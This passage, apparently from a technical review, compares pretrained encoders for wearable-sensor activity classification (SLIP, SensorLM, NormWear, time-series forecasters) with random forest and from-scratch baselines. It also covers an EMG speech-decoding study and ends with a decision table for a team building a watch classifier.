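| NormWear, wearable signals | 79.2 | 70.8 | 72.8 |
| SensorLM, rebuilt, signals and text | 88.8 | 76.6 | 73.6 |
| SLIP, signals and text | 86.3 | 82.4 | 77.1 |
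| Random forest, hand-designed features | 84.2 | 72.4 | 70.2 |
| PatchTST, trained from scratch | 84.5 | 85.7 | 76.2 |

On UCI-HAR, a dataset of phone sensor recordings of everyday activities, all four general time-series models did worse than the random forest. Across the 11 datasets, their averages were close to or below the random forest's. Chronos-2 is a much better forecaster than the original Chronos, but its features were slightly worse for classification, so choosing a backbone by its GIFT-Eval forecasting rank could lead to a poor choice. Only one layer was trained here, so full fine-tuning might narrow these gaps.

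NormWear, which was pretrained on wearable signals, did little better than the random forest on average and worse on UCI-HAR and WISDM. It takes input at 65 readings a second, while the WISDM recordings have 30, so resampling them may have lowered its accuracy.

The network pretrained on 700,000 person-days of accelerometer recordings is better evidence for pretraining on large unlabelled collections. It beat a control trained from scratch on every dataset, but gained least on the largest. Chen and colleagues' results follow a similar pattern, with SLIP beating PatchTST on all eight datasets with fewer than 2,000 training windows and losing on all three with more than 11,000. The watch team's 3,000 windows fall between the two groups.

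### Training a sensor encoder against text

SLIP and SensorLM use text differently from the models that feed signal tokens to a copied text backbone. Each has a separate transformer for signals, the sensor encoder, which learns from text which differences between signals matter. During pretraining, the sensor encoder embeds each window and a text encoder embeds a written description of it. A contrastive loss trains the model to match each window to its own description. This loss has almost the same form as the wav2vec 2.0 loss, with the descriptions in the batch as the candidates. A second term matches descriptions to windows. In a batch with walking, sitting and cycling, the loss falls as the embedding of the walking window moves closer to that of the walking description than to the other two. Both models can also train on a captioning loss, in which a decoder generates the description token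 by token from the signal.

After pretraining, the team can discard the text layers and put a classifier on the sensor encoder. The descriptions work more like detailed labels, so a gain from this method is not evidence that patterns learned from language carry over to signals.

For *SensorLM*, Zhang, Ayush and colleagues (2025) built the largest dataset of sensor recordings paired with text, with 2.5 million days of recordings from 103,643 people who wore Fitbit or Pixel watches. They generated the descriptions automatically at three levels. Statistical descriptions give figures such as the average heart rate, structural ones describe trends and spikes, and semantic ones name logged activities, sleep and moods. The semantic descriptions contain labels, so SensorLM does not learn from unlabelled recordings alone.

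SensorLM would be hard for the watch team to reuse, even though its data come from a similar source. Its input is a whole day of data, with 26 summary features for each minute, so it can't take ten seconds of raw acceleration. Its activity test also draws on the same population as the pretraining data, so the results are weak evidence of how it would perform on a new device.

SLIP accepts raw recordings at different sampling rates. It learns its patch projection for patches of 16 readings and interpolates the weights to fit other patch lengths, so a patch could cover half a second both on a watch that takes 100 readings a second and on one that takes 20. The sensor encoder has 120 million weights and was trained on about 618,000 pairs of signals and generated descriptions, 46 percent of them from health data. The text layers come from Gemma 3, a language model with 270 million weights.

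SLIP's average lead over PatchTST was less than one point, and several of the test sets are small. On the stroke dataset, five models scored 90.91 percent, or 120 of 132 recordings, which suggests that they always predicted the more common class. SLIP got 121 right. Without any labels, SLIP can classify a window by finding the activity name whose embedding is closest to the window's. This gave 28 percent accuracy on the seven UCI-HAR activities, where guessing would give about 14 percent, and 7 percent on the 18 WISDM activities, where guessing would give about 6 percent.

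Chen and colleagues also changed one part of SLIP at a time.

| Version | Classification | Question answering |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 77.1 | 68.9 |
| Captioning loss only | 74.3 | 62.9 |
| Contrastive loss only | 74.8 | 53.1 |
| One fixed patch length | 74.2 | 66.9 |
| Text encoder fully frozen | 73.6 | 60.6 |
| Larger text model | 75.0 | 70.0 |
| About a sixth of the pretraining data | 74.3 | 63.0 |

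Every change lowered the classification score by two to four points, to below that of a PatchTST trained from scratch. Cutting the pretraining data to a sixth had a much larger effect on matching windows to text without labels, where accuracy fell from 39 to 22 percent.

Chen and colleagues conclude that training on descriptions gives more transferable features than training to predict the raw signal. They did not train the same encoder on the same recordings without descriptions, so SLIP's health data may explain part of its lead over the general forecasters. They also credit Gemma's knowledge of language for some of the gains, but they did not test a version with randomly initialized text layers. A larger text model lowered classification accuracy, which they attribute to the two encoders' mismatched sizes.

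### Muscle signals from 27 people

The cleanest comparison of how different starting weights perform on new people uses muscle signals. In *Multi-Subject Pretraining Enables Short-Calibration Personalization for Closed-Corpus Surface EMG Speech Decoding*, Le, Fumagalli and colleagues (2026) used eight electrodes on the face and neck to record 27 people speaking or miming 50 sentences, for about 21 minutes each. A network of convolutional and transformer layers converted the signals into letters.

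The researchers held out each person in turn. They started from random weights or from a released checkpoint trained on 18.7 hours of one person's signals with a different electrode layout. They then trained the model on the other 26 people and fine-tuned it on about 13 minutes of data from the held-out person. The table gives error rates in percent, averaged over all 27 people.

| Starting weights | Trained on 26 others | Fine-tuned on new person | Character error | Word error |
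|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Yes | Yes | 21.7 | 31.9 |
| Random | Yes | Yes | 44.9 | 58.8 |
| Checkpoint | Yes | No | 49.3 | 63.1 |
| Random | Yes | No | 57.8 | 70.7 |
| Checkpoint | No | Yes | 68.0 | 97.2 |

In five of the 27 runs from random weights, the network failed to learn and output nothing, which counts as 100 percent error. For the people in the other 22 runs, the character error was 32.4 percent from random weights and 22.6 percent from the checkpoint. The checkpoint thus made training more reliable and reduced error even when training from random weights worked. Both versions used the same schedule, so settings tuned for random weights might have prevented some of the failures.

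The last row is a second case of poor transfer. The checkpoint was trained on the same kind of signal and the same task, but with another person and electrode layout, and fine-tuning on 14 minutes of data did not make it usable. Too little training may be part of the reason. At the study's batch size, 400 passes over those 14 minutes give about 1,200 updates, compared with about 23,000 for the 26 other people.

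Pretraining on more people lowered the character error. The error was 74.4 percent after pretraining on one other person, fell by 37.7 points between five and 15 people, and was still falling at 26. Three minutes of data from the new person gave an error of 20.5 percent, about the same as the full 13 minutes.

These results hold only for sentences that appeared in training. The other 26 people's recordings included the test sentences, and when the researchers removed those sentences from all training, the character error rose to 78.6 percent. For the watch team, the equivalent would be a model that recognises stair climbing in a new wearer but not an activity missing from its training data. All the training used the known sentences as labels, so the study does not directly measure the value of unlabelled recordings.

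### Data, closeness and cost

*From Tokenizer Bias to Backbone Capability* estimated that a frozen text backbone was worth 15 to 50 million training samples in forecasting. That is not a large saving, because forecasters can train on artificial series or use weights that other groups have already trained and released. No comparable supply of artificial recordings exists for the team's activities, so the case for borrowing weights from text or speech is stronger for those activities.

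How close the pretraining data is to the target data depends on the sensor, its position, the sampling rate, the wearers and the task, among other things. In the muscle study, training from random weights on nine hours of recordings from 26 people with the right electrode layout gave a lower error than 18.7 hours from one person with another layout, even though some runs failed. Sharing a sensor type is not enough. Narain and colleagues found that accelerometer-pretrained models outperformed speech features on ten-second wrist windows but mostly did worse on two-second windows.

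| What the team has | What to try first | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A forecasting task | A small released forecaster, without fine-tuning | Tuning a statistical baseline to compare with it |
| A released model trained on similar sensors | That model's encoder with a new output layer | Matching its sampling rate and input format |
| Many unlabelled recordings from similar sensors | Pretraining on those recordings | Computation, and checking the gain on new people |
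| Labelled recordings from 15 or more other people with the same sensor | Training on those people, from a released checkpoint if one exists | Recruiting and labelling |
| Only signals from unrelated fields | A small network trained from scratch | Little |
| Few labels and no related signals | Speech or text weights, with a small network as the control | A large network that may bring no gain |

The watch team probably falls in the second row, because public accelerometer models exist. It could test a released wearable encoder, SLIP and the random forest on the same held-out volunteers as its text backbone. Extracting frozen features from 3,000 windows and training a linear layer on them takes little computation, so the team can make this comparison before adapting GPT-2.
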